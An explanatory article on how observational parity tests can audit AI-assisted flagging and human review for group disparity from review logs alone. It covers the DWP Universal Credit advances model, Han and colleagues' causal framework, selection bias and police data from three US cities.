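# Detecting group disparity from flagged and reviewed cases alone: can observational parity tests audit AI decisions?

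## What a decision log records and what it leaves out

Many organizations use an AI system to choose which cases staff should examine. The system scores each welfare claim, social media post or payment as it arrives, sends the suspicious ones to staff and lets the rest through. Staff then decide whether to refuse the claim, take down the post or block the payment. An audit for group disparity checks whether this process treats two groups, such as two nationalities or age bands, differently when their members have behaved alike in similar circumstances.

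Auditors often have to work from an incomplete file. It lists the cases that reached a reviewer, each person's group, and the reviewer's decision. It omits cases the system never flagged, and it doesn't establish who actually broke a rule, since the reviewer may be wrong. In 2024, Han, Miller and colleagues proposed an observational parity test for such files in *A Causal Framework To Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*. The test compares how often officials act against flagged people from two groups. A gap can reveal that some step in the process is unequal, even when nobody knows who the real offenders are. The researchers tried the test on police records and suggested that AI-assisted policing and recruitment could use it too. Its usefulness there depends first on what the organization recorded.

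### One case, from request to decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a process of this kind for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, describes a machine-learning classifier that uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model flagged the case. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department has since begun testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review and also leaves every decision to staff.

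When a request for an advance arrives, the claimant either has lied about their circumstances or has not. The *violation*, C, equals 1 if they lied and 0 otherwise. In other settings, C stands for whatever hidden fact the decision should track, such as whether a post breaks the rules or whether a borrower would default. The request also has a *context*, U, which is the set of factors that affect both violations and decisions, such as the place or the type of claim.

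Next the model scores the request. If the score is high enough, the request goes to an employee and the *flag*, R, equals 1. Otherwise R equals 0, and the money typically goes out the same day unless another fraud control selects the request. People can also flag cases. In the police setting that Han and colleagues studied, R marks a report to the police, often a call to the emergency number. Last comes the *action*, Y, which equals 1 if the employee refuses the advance and 0 if the employee approves it. Y always stands for the adverse decision, which in other settings means removing a post, denying a loan or using force. In the police setting, a stop comes between the flag and the action, but the test counts an action only if a stop came first, so it treats the stop and the action together.

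Of these quantities, Han and colleagues list the group, the flag and the action as observed, the context as partly observed and the violation as unobserved. A log of actions (Y) can easily be mistaken for a log of violations (C). DWP's fairness assessment of its advances tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if the employee then refused payment. An honest claimant who was flagged and wrongly refused would therefore count as a detected fraud. The assessment's "true discovery rate" is the action rate among flagged cases, P(Y = 1 | R = 1).

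Group membership can also be missing. Claimants may answer optional equality questions, but the department uses the answers only when at least 70% of the relevant people have given them. Too few of the people the model flagged had done so. The department therefore had usable data on only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age, which it could work out from dates of birth. An auditor could not have compared ethnic groups, even if the rest of the log was complete.

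### Full logs, review logs and action logs

A *full log* records every case the system handled, flagged or not. A *review log* records every flagged case, whatever the reviewer decided. An *action log* records only the cases the reviewer acted on.

With a full log, an auditor can calculate how often the system flags each group, by dividing flagged cases by all cases, and how often each group is subject to the action, among everyone or only among flagged people. A review log omits the total number of cases, so an auditor cannot calculate the flag rate from it. It does record the number of flagged people, and dividing actions by flags gives P(Y = 1 | R = 1) for each group and each context, which is the only rate the observational parity test needs.

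An action log doesn't include the denominator needed to calculate refusal rates. For example, a log might list 300 refusals in one group and 100 in another. If 3,000 people were flagged in the first group and 1,000 in the second, reviewers refused 10% of each. If 400 people were flagged in each group, the refusal rates were 75% and 25%.

DWP holds a full log, and its published welfare figures for the year to March 2025 compare groups by flag rate across all scored requests and by refusal rate across flagged requests. The model flagged people who were not UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Among flagged requests, employees refused people who were not UK nationals at 0.97 times the rate for UK nationals, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor with only the review log would have found no significant difference in refusal rates and would not have seen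 the gap in flag rates.

The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but employees refused flagged claimants in the older group at only 0.58 times the rate for the younger group. A review log would therefore make the department look lenient toward older claimants. Multiplying the two ratios shows that a request from the older group was about 1.6 times as likely to be both flagged and refused.

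None of these ratios establishes discrimination. Fraud may be more common among requests made in one group's name. DWP also points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can resemble honest requests from a group the fraudster does not belong to. The department concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination, but decided to retrain the model because of the mismatches by age and nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality in the handling of advances. Its case summary, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), gives the outcome as no further action.

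DWP told a parliamentary committee that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the same model had marked as high risk. An action log can provide this kind of count, but calculating a refusal rate also requires the total number of flagged requests. Breaking down the 7,000 by nationality or age would not supply that total, and DWP withholds the frequency and scale of the model's use from its public record of the tool.

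### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the logs relate to the hidden fact. Of 1,000 people from one group, all in the same context, 200 are violators and 800 are innocent. The system flags 80% of the violators and 10% of the innocent. Reviewers then act against 90% of the flagged violators and 30% of the flagged innocents.

| | People | Flagged | Acted against |
|---|---|---|---|
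| Violators (C = 1) | 200 | 160 | 144 |
| Innocent (C = 0) | 800 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 168 |

Of the 240 flagged people, 80 are innocent. The *false-flag share*, which is the share of a group's flagged cases in which there was no violation, is therefore one third. Han and colleagues write it as ξ (xi).

An auditor with the full log would have 1,000 entries and could calculate that the system flagged 24% of the group and that reviewers acted against 70% of those flagged (168 of 240), or 16.8% of the whole group. With the review log, the auditor would have 240 entries and could calculate only the 70%. With the action log, the auditor would have 168 entries and could not calculate any rate.

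All three logs contain only figures from the bottom row of the table. The table can split people into violators and innocents because the example stipulates who is which. In practice, nobody would have investigated the 760 people the system passed over, 40 of whom are violators in this example, and the log would not separate the reviewers' 144 correct actions from their 24 mistaken ones. Quite different conduct could also produce the 70% figure. Reviewers would still act in 168 of 240 cases if they acted against 80% of flagged violators and 50% of flagged innocents, or against 70% of flagged people regardless of what they had done.

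The flagged people in the example also differ greatly from the group as a whole. Violators are 20% of the 1,000 people, 67% of the flagged and about 5% of the rest. Any useful flagging system has this effect, since its purpose is to send reviewers a higher share of violators. But if it concentrates violators to a different degree in another group, the flagged people in the two groups will differ even if the groups as a whole are alike.

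### Selection bias

*Selection bias* arises when the things being compared affect which cases enter the data. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population, but they are strongly negatively correlated within the school, because a pupil who is poor at sport must have been admitted for academic ability, and vice versa. Anyone who studied only the school's pupils might wrongly conclude that sport harms academic ability. Epidemiologists call this form of selection bias collider bias, because two influences "collide" in determining who enters the sample.

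Their medical example is closer to an audit, because one of its two influences is group membership. Early in the Covid pandemic, Britain mainly tested health workers and people ill enough for hospital. In a simplified version, 100 health workers and 100 other people catch the virus, and 20 of the health workers and 10 of the others become severely ill. If every infected health worker is tested, but only the severely ill among the others are, the test records will contain 100 health workers, 20% of them severely ill, and 10 other people, all severely ill. The infected health workers were twice as likely as the others to become severely ill, but the records make their job look protective.

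An analyst can draw wrong conclusions about causes even when making claims only about tested people, as Griffith and colleagues explain. The way the sample was selected distorts the association between being a health worker and being ill, so health workers can appear less ill even though their job does not make anyone in the sample less ill.

The warning also applies to records that a decision itself creates. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police files contain only encounters that "escalated to the point of triggering a reporting requirement". In their example, officers stop white people only when they see them commit a serious crime, such as an assault, but stop nonwhite people whatever they are doing. The white people in the file will then be more dangerous on average, and officers will use force against a larger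 share of them. An analyst who compares the two rates of force will report a bias against white people, even though the officers are biased only against nonwhite people.

Adding control variables does not reliably repair this. Some police files do note whether a suspect was violent, and an analyst can adjust for that, but much else that moved the officer to make the stop, such as a growing suspicion, goes unrecorded. For any particular stop of a minority civilian, moreover, nobody can observe whether the officer would have stopped a white person in the same circumstances. (Whether such records can still support an estimate of how large the bias is remains a matter of dispute among statisticians.)

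The older welfare claimants fit the same pattern. A low refusal rate after a high flag rate could mean that employees are more lenient with people aged 55 to 65. It could also mean that the model sends them a larger proportion of honest people from that age group, whom they rightly approve. DWP chose the second explanation and took the mismatch as evidence that the model was working less well than expected. That is plausible, particularly as employees do not know which cases the model sent, but the refusal rates alone fit either explanation.

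Han and colleagues accept all of this. They compare action rates among flagged people only to test whether flagging and review could both have been equal. They do not assume that flagged and unflagged cases have the same make-up, or define fairness as equal action rates among flagged people. Unequal flagging makes the comparison an unreliable measure of how reviewers behave, but it is one of the things the test is meant to detect.

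## The observational parity test and why it can do without the hidden fact

The observational parity test is an argument by contradiction. An auditor supposes that flagging and review both treat two groups alike, works out what the review log would then have to contain, and rejects that supposition if the real log differs. The auditor must still assume one thing about the hidden fact, that violations are equally common in both groups once context is held fixed. Most doubts about the test concern that assumption.

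### The causal model

Han and colleagues draw the process as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable may influence another. Context (U) has arrows to everything else. Violation (C) has arrows to the flag (R) and the action (Y), since a guilty person is more likely to receive both. The flag has an arrow to the action, which cannot happen without it. Group membership (D) also has arrows to the flag and the action, so unequal treatment could arise at either step.

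No arrow joins group and violation. The researchers call this the model's only assumption, and put it in words: "it is the context that makes someone criminal (or not), not their race." Formally, group and violation are independent given context:

P(C = 1 | D = majority, U = u) = P(C = 1 | D = minority, U = u)

The test assumes that people in the same circumstances have the same violation rate, whatever their group. The groups' overall rates can still differ. If violations are common in poor districts and one group mostly lives in them, that group will have a higher overall rate.

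### Two kinds of parity and one visible gap

*Parity in flagging* holds in a context if violators from both groups are equally likely to be flagged, and innocent people from one group are as likely to be flagged as innocent people from the other. This means P(R = 1 | D, C = c, U = u) does not depend on D, whether c is 0 or 1. *Parity in review* is the same condition applied to the review of flagged cases, so P(Y = 1 | R = 1, D, C = c, U = u) does not depend on D. Han and colleagues call these parity in reporting and parity in law enforcement.

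They define both causally, by what would happen if someone could change a person's group and nothing else. They concede that the idea of manipulating race is controversial, and suggest instead imagining two people in the same context who are identical except for how others perceive their race. If the graph is right, these hypothetical probabilities equal the ordinary conditional ones above, so anyone who knew C could calculate them. The result is a causal version of equalized odds, a fairness standard that requires a system to have the same rate of catching the guilty in every group, and the same rate of wrongly accusing the innocent in every group.

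Since nobody records C, an auditor cannot check either parity directly. The review log does give the *observational disparity*:

Δ(u) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, D = majority, U = u) − P(Y = 1 | R = 1, D = minority, U = u)

A negative value means that reviewers act more often against flagged people from the minority. Han and colleagues prove that if both parities hold in context u, then Δ(u) = 0. So if Δ(u) is not zero, at least one of the parities fails in that context.

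### The proof

Take a single context, and let v be the share of people in it who are violators. By the independence assumption, v is the same for both groups. Let f₁ be the chance that the system flags a violator and f₀ the chance that it flags an innocent person. Parity in flagging makes these the same for both groups as well. Flagged violators then make up f₁v of each group, flagged innocents make up f₀(1 − v), and the odds that a flagged person is a violator are

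f₁v / [f₀(1 − v)] = [v / (1 − v)] × [f₁ / f₀]

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on group, so flagged people include the same mix of violators and innocents in each group. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 people were violators, and the system flagged 80% of violators and 10% of innocents. The odds that a person was a violator were 1 to 4 before flagging. Flagging multiplied those odds by 8 (80% / 10%), making them 2 to 1, so the false-flag share (ξ) was one third.

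Now let a₁ be the chance that reviewers act against a flagged violator and a₀ the chance that they act against a flagged innocent. The action rate among flagged people is an average of the two, weighted by the mix:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) = a₁(1 − ξ) + a₀ξ

Parity in review makes a₁ and a₀ the same for both groups, and the previous step showed that ξ is the same too. The action rates must therefore match, so Δ(u) = 0. In the example, reviewers acted against 90% of flagged violators and 30% of flagged innocents, so the overall rate was 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 70%. A minority of 500 people with 100 violators would have 80 flagged violators and 40 flagged innocents. Reviewers would act against 72 of those violators and 12 of those innocents, which is 84 of 120 people, or 70% again.

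Han and colleagues' proof requires only that v, the flag rates and the two separate action rates each be equal across groups. If they are, the two sides are equal whatever those values are, so the auditor can run the test without knowing them or who broke the rules.

Δ(u) can also be zero when treatment is unequal, so the result holds in one direction only. Suppose the system flags 80% of violators and 10% of innocents in the minority, but only 40% and 5% in the majority. Minority people then run twice the risk of review and, if reviewers are even-handed, twice the risk of action. But f₁/f₀ is 8 in both groups, so the flagged people have the same mix of violators and innocents, and Δ(u) is zero. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) proves the general point for medical trials in which some patients die. If the chance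 of survival is one factor for the treatment multiplied by another for the patient's health, treatment and health remain unrelated among the survivors. In an audit, flagging takes the place of survival, so if a system multiplies everyone's chance of a flag in one group by the same amount, the action rates among flagged people do not reveal it. DWP's figures would fit this pattern, since they differ sharply by nationality for flags but hardly at all for refusals.

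### Why the gap is not an estimate of bias

Restricting an analysis to flagged cases can create a false link between the things that influence flagging, as the Covid test records showed. The parity test also uses only flagged cases, but it avoids this problem because the hypothesis under test removes one of the influences. If flagging ignores group, then once context is fixed, only violation status influences the flag, so the restriction cannot create a false link between violation status and group.

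Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they recruit people with and without a disease and compare their past exposure to a hazard. Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, states that such a study avoids selection bias when, among people with the same disease status and measured background, exposure does not affect who enters the study. Parity in flagging is the same condition, with group as the exposure, violation as the disease and the flag as entry into the study. When it holds, the odds ratio between group and violation is the same among flagged people as among everyone in the context. Independence between group and violation makes that ratio 1 in the context, so it is also 1 among flagged people.

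The test loses this protection if flagging depends on group. Suppose both groups have 200 violators per 1,000 people and reviewers treat everyone alike, but the system flags 20% of minority innocents instead of 10%. The minority's 320 flagged cases are then half violators and half innocents. Reviewers act against 144 of these violators and 48 of these innocents, or 60% of the flagged cases. The majority's rate is still 70%, so Δ is +0.10.

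An auditor could correctly conclude that something was unequal. But concluding that reviewers were 10 percentage points harsher on the majority would be wrong about the stage at which the disparity arose, its size and whom it harmed, because the only people treated worse in this example are innocent members of the minority. Interpreting Δ(u) as the amount of bias in review requires a further assumption, called subset ignorability, about how flagged people in the two groups compare.

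Other statistical tests have the same limited aim. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) includes a test for whether a treatment has any effect on an outcome. The test uses several background factors that influence who receives the treatment. If the treatment has no effect, looking only at people with the same outcome creates no link between a valid factor and the others, so a link is evidence of an effect. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026) also presents tests that detect whether an effect exists but do not estimate its sign or size.

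### Chance differences and repeated testing

Even under perfect parity, two action rates calculated from a finite number of cases will rarely match exactly. For each context, Han and colleagues therefore compute a 95% confidence interval:

Δ̂(u) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the action rates among flagged people in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers flagged, and Δ̂(u) is p₁ − p₂. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor rejects parity in that context. In the last example, with 240 flagged majority cases and 320 flagged minority cases, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the auditor would report a disparity.

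The formula accounts only for chance variation. In the police data, for instance, officers recorded race only for people they stopped, so the researchers had to infer the racial make-up of the people callers reported but officers didn't stop. The interval doesn't account for any error in those inferred numbers.

Testing many contexts creates a bigger problem. New York City has 77 police precincts, and Han and colleagues tested each one separately. Even if both parities held in every precinct, about 5% of the intervals, or roughly 4, would exclude zero by chance. If the precincts' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%, so an auditor who declared a city unequal because one precinct failed would be wrong about almost every fair city of that size.

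Han and colleagues report what share of precincts had a significant gap in each direction. This is more informative because false alarms should be few and split about equally between the two directions, so a large number of gaps in one direction is hard to attribute to chance. An auditor who wants to guarantee that the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% can divide that 5% by the number of tests. With 77 precincts, this means replacing 1.96 in the formula with about 3.41, which makes every interval 74% wider, so the auditor misses more real disparities.

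Two of the same researchers later used a less wasteful method of controlling false alarms. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. They asked whether the tool's risk category accounts for racial differences in how soon people are rearrested after release. Their causal model resembles the earlier one in assuming that, given context and risk category, race has no direct effect on the time to rearrest. They test whether context also has no direct effect, so that the risk category captures everything relevant. If so, Black and white defendants in the same category should be rearrested at the same pace.

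For each day of follow-up, the researchers compared the number of white defendants rearrested so far with the number expected if race made no difference. They used the log-rank test, a standard method that accounts for people who leave the data early, such as those returned to custody for breaking probation rules. They then took the largest gap on any day. To see how large a gap chance alone could produce, they randomly shuffled the race labels within the risk category and recalculated the largest gap, repeating this 2,000 times. Under the hypothesis, the labels are interchangeable, so the real gap should look like one of the shuffled ones. The hypothesis is rejected if the real gap exceeds all but the top 5% of them. Because the researchers also took the largest gap on any day for each shuffle, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the follow-up is at most 5%.

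The data covered 8,690 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,410 were rearrested. In the low-risk category, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often than white defendants (p = 0.0005, the smallest value that 2,000 shuffles can give). The difference became detectable after 270 days. The test found no significant difference in the medium-risk or high-risk category. The guarantee covers each category separately, but the low-risk result remains significant after correcting for testing three categories. The difference also remained when the researchers compared only people with identical scores on the tool's ten-point scale (p = 0.033), and when they moved 10% of defendants between categories in the direction that would weaken it.

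An auditor could adapt the method to the parity test by treating contexts as the researchers treated days. The auditor would repeatedly shuffle the group labels among flagged cases within each context and record the largest standardized gap across all contexts after each shuffle. This requires a group label on every flagged case, which the police files lacked.

### When violation rates differ

Neither a wider interval nor a permutation test helps if the independence assumption is false. In the worked example, 300 of every 1,000 minority people might be violators, against 200 in the majority, while the system and the reviewers still treat everyone alike, at the original rates.

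| Per 1,000 people | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged violators | 160 | 240 |
| Flagged innocents | 80 | 70 |
| All flagged | 240 | 310 |
| Acted against | 168 | 237 |
| Action rate among flagged | 70% | 76% |

Δ is about −0.06, which would wrongly suggest to an auditor who trusted the assumption that the minority was treated unequally. With only these 550 flagged cases, the interval would run from −0.14 to +0.01, and the auditor would reach no verdict. With ten times as many cases and the same rates, it would run from −0.09 to −0.04, and the auditor would be more confident in the false conclusion.

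Logs from automated systems can be very large, so even small differences in violation rates matter. If 22% of the minority and 20% of the majority were violators, Δ would be only about −0.016, but about 6,500 flagged cases in each group would typically be enough to make it statistically significant. An auditor with a huge log should therefore consider the size of the gap and how small a difference in violation rates could have produced it.

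The same failure can hide real discrimination. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 minority people are violators, and the system flags 80 of them along with 90 innocent minority people. Even-handed reviewers would act against 72 of the flagged violators and 27 of the flagged innocent people. If biased reviewers act against the same 72 violators but 47 of the innocent people, they act against 119 of the 170 flagged, which is 70%, exactly the majority's rate. Δ is then zero, although reviewers act against more than half of the innocent minority people they see, compared with 30% in the majority.

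### What counts as the same context

How believable the assumption is depends on what U contains. Han and colleagues describe context as social and economic conditions and "all other conditions that might lead an individual to commit a crime." A context that broad makes the assumption almost true by definition, but no log includes all of those conditions. For the police data, they used the precinct as a stand-in, reasoning that its residents are fairly similar economically and are served by the same officers. The precinct is measurable, but the assumption then becomes a factual claim that violation rates do not differ by race within a precinct, which may well be wrong.

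A coarse stand-in can produce the entire false alarm in the table. Suppose the 1,000 people in each group come from the same two districts, and that for both groups 10% of people in the first district and 50% in the second are violators. The majority has 750 people in the first district and 250 in the second, so it has 75 + 125 = 200 violators. The minority is split evenly, so it has 50 + 250 = 300. An auditor who tests each district separately will find no gap beyond chance, but one whose log records only the city will find the gap of −0.06.

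Coarse contexts also mix reviewers or officers with different habits. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, examined this problem in records of New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. Officers who are quick to use force may spend more time in the parts of a patrol area where more minority people live. Minority civilians would then experience more force even if each officer treated everybody alike. Assuming plausible levels of discrimination in stops, the researchers found a substantial racial disparity in the use of force. But this disparity could arise without discrimination in force if officers in the same context differed slightly in how likely they were to meet minority civilians. The researchers used census data to check whether differences that large were possible, since officers can choose where to patrol but cannot change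 who lives there. Most patrol areas were mixed enough to allow them. The analysis does not show that such differences occurred, and it concerns whom officers meet rather than who breaks the law, but it suggests that a patrol area, let alone a precinct, is too large to treat as a single context without checking.

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with census block groups, small areas of 600 to 3,000 residents, and report that the results were qualitatively unchanged. This makes it less likely that differences between neighborhoods within a precinct explain the gaps. The repeated analysis does not account for differences between people in the same neighborhood, such as age or income, or between the kinds of incident that callers report.

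The COMPAS result shows the limits of a different stand-in for context, the risk score, which summarizes a person's criminal history, age and other background. Black and white defendants with the same low score had different rearrest rates, which Han, Greenewald and Shah tentatively attribute to unequal access to housing, jobs and support. The gap shows that people with the same score can face quite different circumstances, but it doesn't prove a difference in offending, because rearrests also depend on how closely police watch people.

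The assumption is easiest to accept when the log records the main causes of violations and people from both groups enter a context for similar reasons. It is therefore more plausible for expense claims from staff who do the same job in the same office than for all the benefit claims in a city. It is hardest to accept when violators can choose which group they appear to belong to, as benefit fraudsters may, because the recorded group can then be linked to fraud no matter how finely the auditor divides the cases.

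Finer contexts also make gaps harder to detect. If an auditor splits 240 flagged cases per group into ten equal contexts, each has 24 cases per group, and at an action rate of around 70% a gap must reach about 26 percentage points to count as significant. The auditor must also correct for ten tests instead of one. Some details do not belong in the context at all. Kenah excludes any background variable that the exposure, here group membership, influences. On a social media platform, an account's record of past removals may predict whether its next post breaks the rules, but if earlier flagging was unequal, the record is partly a product of group membership. Comparing only accounts with the same record could then hide some of the unequal treatment the auditor is looking for.

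## Locating the source of a disparity, and the police data on which the test was tried

When an auditor finds a gap in action rates, the organization needs to know whether to change the flagging system or the review. Han and colleagues accept that, in general, nobody can work this out from records that omit who broke the rules. But they describe some conditions in which the sign of Δ(u) indicates a source, and they apply that reasoning to emergency calls and police stops in three American cities.

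### The gap as a difference between two averages

The proof that Δ(u) is zero under parity used the same action rates and false-flag share for both groups. Without parity, each group has its own. Let a₁ (the action rate against flagged violators), a₀ (the rate against flagged innocents) and ξ now describe only the majority, and let a₁′, a₀′ and ξ′ be the same quantities for the minority. Subtracting the minority's weighted average from the majority's gives

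Δ(u) = [a₁(1 − ξ) + a₀ξ] − [a₁′(1 − ξ′) + a₀′ξ′]

An auditor with the review log knows the total in each bracket and nothing inside it. Six unknown quantities produce those two totals, so many different processes fit the same log. Rearranging the formula separates the possible sources of a gap:

Δ(u) = ξ(a₀ − a₀′) + (1 − ξ)(a₁ − a₁′) + (a₁′ − a₀′)(ξ′ − ξ)

Unequal treatment of flagged innocents contributes ξ(a₀ − a₀′), and unequal treatment of flagged violators contributes (1 − ξ)(a₁ − a₁′). The rest, (a₁′ − a₀′)(ξ′ − ξ), comes from a difference in who gets flagged. This third term also depends on how well reviewers tell violators from innocents. If they acted against both at the same rate, the mix of the two among the flagged would not affect Δ(u).

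### When nearly everyone flagged is innocent, or guilty

Han and colleagues describe three scenarios, which differ in the size of the false-flag share. Their example of a share close to 1 is airport security, where almost everyone screened is innocent. The formula then reduces to roughly a₀ − a₀′, so a negative gap means that screeners act more often against innocent members of the minority. Flagging cannot cause the gap, because the airport screens every passenger.

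The share must be closer to 1 when screeners act against innocent people less often. Suppose 1 passenger in 1,000 carries something forbidden, and screeners detain 0.1% of innocent passengers from both groups. If they detain 80% of the majority's violators but only 40% of the minority's, the overall detention rates are about 0.18% and 0.14%. The whole gap comes from how screeners treat violators, even though 99.9% of the people screened are innocent.

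The researchers' example of a false-flag share close to zero is policing with accurate AI, such as sensors that recognize gunshots and cameras that match faces in the street to those of wanted criminals. If almost everyone the system flags is guilty, the formula reduces to roughly a₁ − a₁′, and a gap means that police treat guilty people from the two groups differently. The researchers add that they are not advocating such systems. The conclusion depends on the alerts being nearly always right, which someone would have to measure for each system.

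Everyday police work falls in between. Members of the public call the emergency number, 911, about real crimes and about innocent people, so all three parts of the formula can matter. Han and colleagues deal with this by assuming two of the parts away and interpreting what is left:

| Assumed equal across groups | What remains of Δ(u) | If Δ(u) is negative | If Δ(u) is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
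| False-flag shares, and action against flagged violators | ξ(a₀ − a₀′) | Police are harsher on innocent minority people | Police are harsher on innocent majority people |
| False-flag shares, and action against flagged innocents | (1 − ξ)(a₁ − a₁′) | Police are harsher on minority violators | Police are harsher on majority violators |
| Action against violators, and action against innocents | (a₁ − a₀)(ξ′ − ξ) | Flagged majority people are more often innocent | Flagged minority people are more often innocent |

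The bottom row assumes that police act more often against violators than against innocent people, so its signs are the opposite of those in the other two rows. If even-handed police act more often against flagged minority people, callers must be reporting the majority on weaker grounds.

An auditor cannot determine from the review log which row applies, and has to choose based on other evidence or a view about which kind of bias is plausible. All three parts may also be present at once, in which case no single row is right.

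### How over-flagging can look like favoritism

The earlier example, with 200 violators in each group of 1,000, shows how misleading the sign can be. Suppose the system flags 30% of the minority's innocent people instead of 10%, while reviewers still treat everyone alike.

| Per 1,000 people | Majority | Minority, over-flagged | Minority, over-flagged and reviewed more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
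| Flagged violators | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged innocents | 80 | 240 | 240 |
| Violators acted against | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Innocents acted against | 24 | 72 | 136 |
| Action rate among flagged | 70% | 54% | 70% |
| Δ | | +0.16 | 0 |
| Action rate among all innocents | 3% | 9% | 17% |

Reviewers act against 216 of the 400 flagged minority people, or 54%, so Δ is +0.16. An innocent member of the minority is three times as likely as an innocent member of the majority to suffer the action, yet Δ on its face suggests that the process favors the minority. The extra innocent people the system flagged enlarge the denominator of the minority's action rate, and reviewers clear most of them, so the rate falls.

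In the last column, reviewers are also biased. They act against 136 of the 240 flagged innocent minority people, rather than 72. This raises the minority's rate to 280 of 400, again 70%, so Δ is zero. In the rearranged formula, harsher review of innocents contributes −0.089 and over-flagging contributes +0.089, so the two biases against the minority cancel out. The process now acts against 17% of all innocent minority people and 3% of innocent majority people, but an auditor with the review log would find no gap.

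An auditor with a full log would do better here. The system flags 40% of the minority and 24% of the majority, and the process ends in action against 28% of the minority and 17% of the majority. If the auditor assumed that violations are equally common in both groups, they could detect the disparity from these rates.

A positive Δ can arise even if the system doesn't flag too many innocent people. The false-flag share depends on the ratio between the flag rates for innocents and for violators, so it also rises when the system misses violators. If the system flagged the usual 10% of minority innocents but only about 27% of minority violators, innocents would again make up 60% of the flagged, giving the same action rate of 54% and the same Δ of +0.16. The process would then be lenient toward guilty members of the minority and, if the violations have victims, would fail those victims.

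### Calls and stops in New York, New Orleans and Seattle

Han and colleagues tried the test on public records of 911 calls and police stops. In these data, R = 1 means somebody called 911. They compared white people, whom they call the majority, with Black people and with Hispanic people, and tested each police precinct or district separately. The Seattle results appear in their longer preprint.

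| | New York | New Orleans | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2018–2020 | 2014–2020 | 2015–2019 |
| Precincts or districts | 77 | 8 | 5 |
| 911 calls | 19,509,773 | 2,160,679 | 722,863 |
| Stops | 34,009 | 349,942 | 29,743 |
| Stops that began with a call | 21,130 | 134,746 | 16,414 |
| Share of calls leading to a stop | 0.11% | 6.24% | 2.27% |
| Share of stops that began with a call | 62% | 39% | 55% |
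| Most significant gaps | Negative | Positive | Negative |

For New York, the researchers labeled each incident with the highest level of force an officer used, then set Y = 1 if that level met or exceeded a chosen threshold, such as handcuffing. For Seattle, the actions were frisks and arrests.

In New York, most of the statistically significant gaps were negative at most levels of force. A negative gap means that, among people whom callers reported, police were more likely to use force against Black or Hispanic people than against white people in the same precinct. Seattle's gaps were also fairly consistently negative, although the researchers left out some comparisons of white and Hispanic people that produced no significant results. In New Orleans, most of the significant gaps were positive for both Black and Hispanic people.

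Although the data include millions of calls, some of the evidence rests on small numbers. New York precincts averaged about 250,000 calls each over the three years but only about 270 stops that began with a call, and there can be no more actions than stops. Seattle has five precincts, so each accounts for 20% of the city's result.

The cities are also hard to compare. A call in New Orleans was almost 60 times as likely as a call in New York to lead to a recorded stop. Police behavior alone probably does not explain so large a difference, and the two forces may well record different encounters as stops.

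The test covers only what happens after a call. It excludes stops that officers made without a call, which were 61% of stops in New Orleans and 38% in New York. In those stops, an officer chooses whom to approach, so a police force could discriminate heavily on patrol without affecting Δ(u).

The "calls" in NYC OpenData's *NYPD Calls for Service (Historic)*, the city's public file of entries in its 911 system, include entries that officers started themselves as well as those from members of the public. An analyst who left the officers' entries in would be treating some police decisions as reports from the public, and could not separate bias in reporting from bias in policing.

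### Why the researchers blamed callers in New Orleans

Han and colleagues concluded that the disparity in New Orleans probably came from over-reporting of minorities to 911. They assumed that police there were even-handed because, if reporting were fair, the positive gap would imply that police were biased against white people, "which is not a likely scenario." For New York, they judged that the likely source was police action against minority people.

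Both attributions rest on the researchers' prior view of which biases are plausible. The calculation is the same in the two cities, and only the sign of the gap differs. The gaps would fit equally well if a skeptic switched the explanations, blaming police bias against white people in New Orleans and over-reporting of innocent white people in New York.

The researchers state their conclusion with varying confidence. In the abstract, they call over-reporting "the likely reason" for the New Orleans result, while in the caption to their results they write "we conclude" that the source lies in the calls. *The Police or the Public?*, a summary by MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, more cautiously describes the result as "potentially due to reporting bias against minority citizens," which suits the evidence better.

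Evidence from outside the study does make anti-white policing in New Orleans hard to believe. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, a federal investigation of the city's police found strong indications of discrimination by race and ethnicity. In 2012 the Justice Department filed a complaint together with a proposed consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces. WWNO (2024), the local public radio station, reports that Black people accounted for more than 80% of the police department's uses of force in every year from 2016 through 2023. In a city that Newsday describes as just over 50% Black, that is a large disparity. (It also means that the study's "majority" is not the larger group in New Orleans.)

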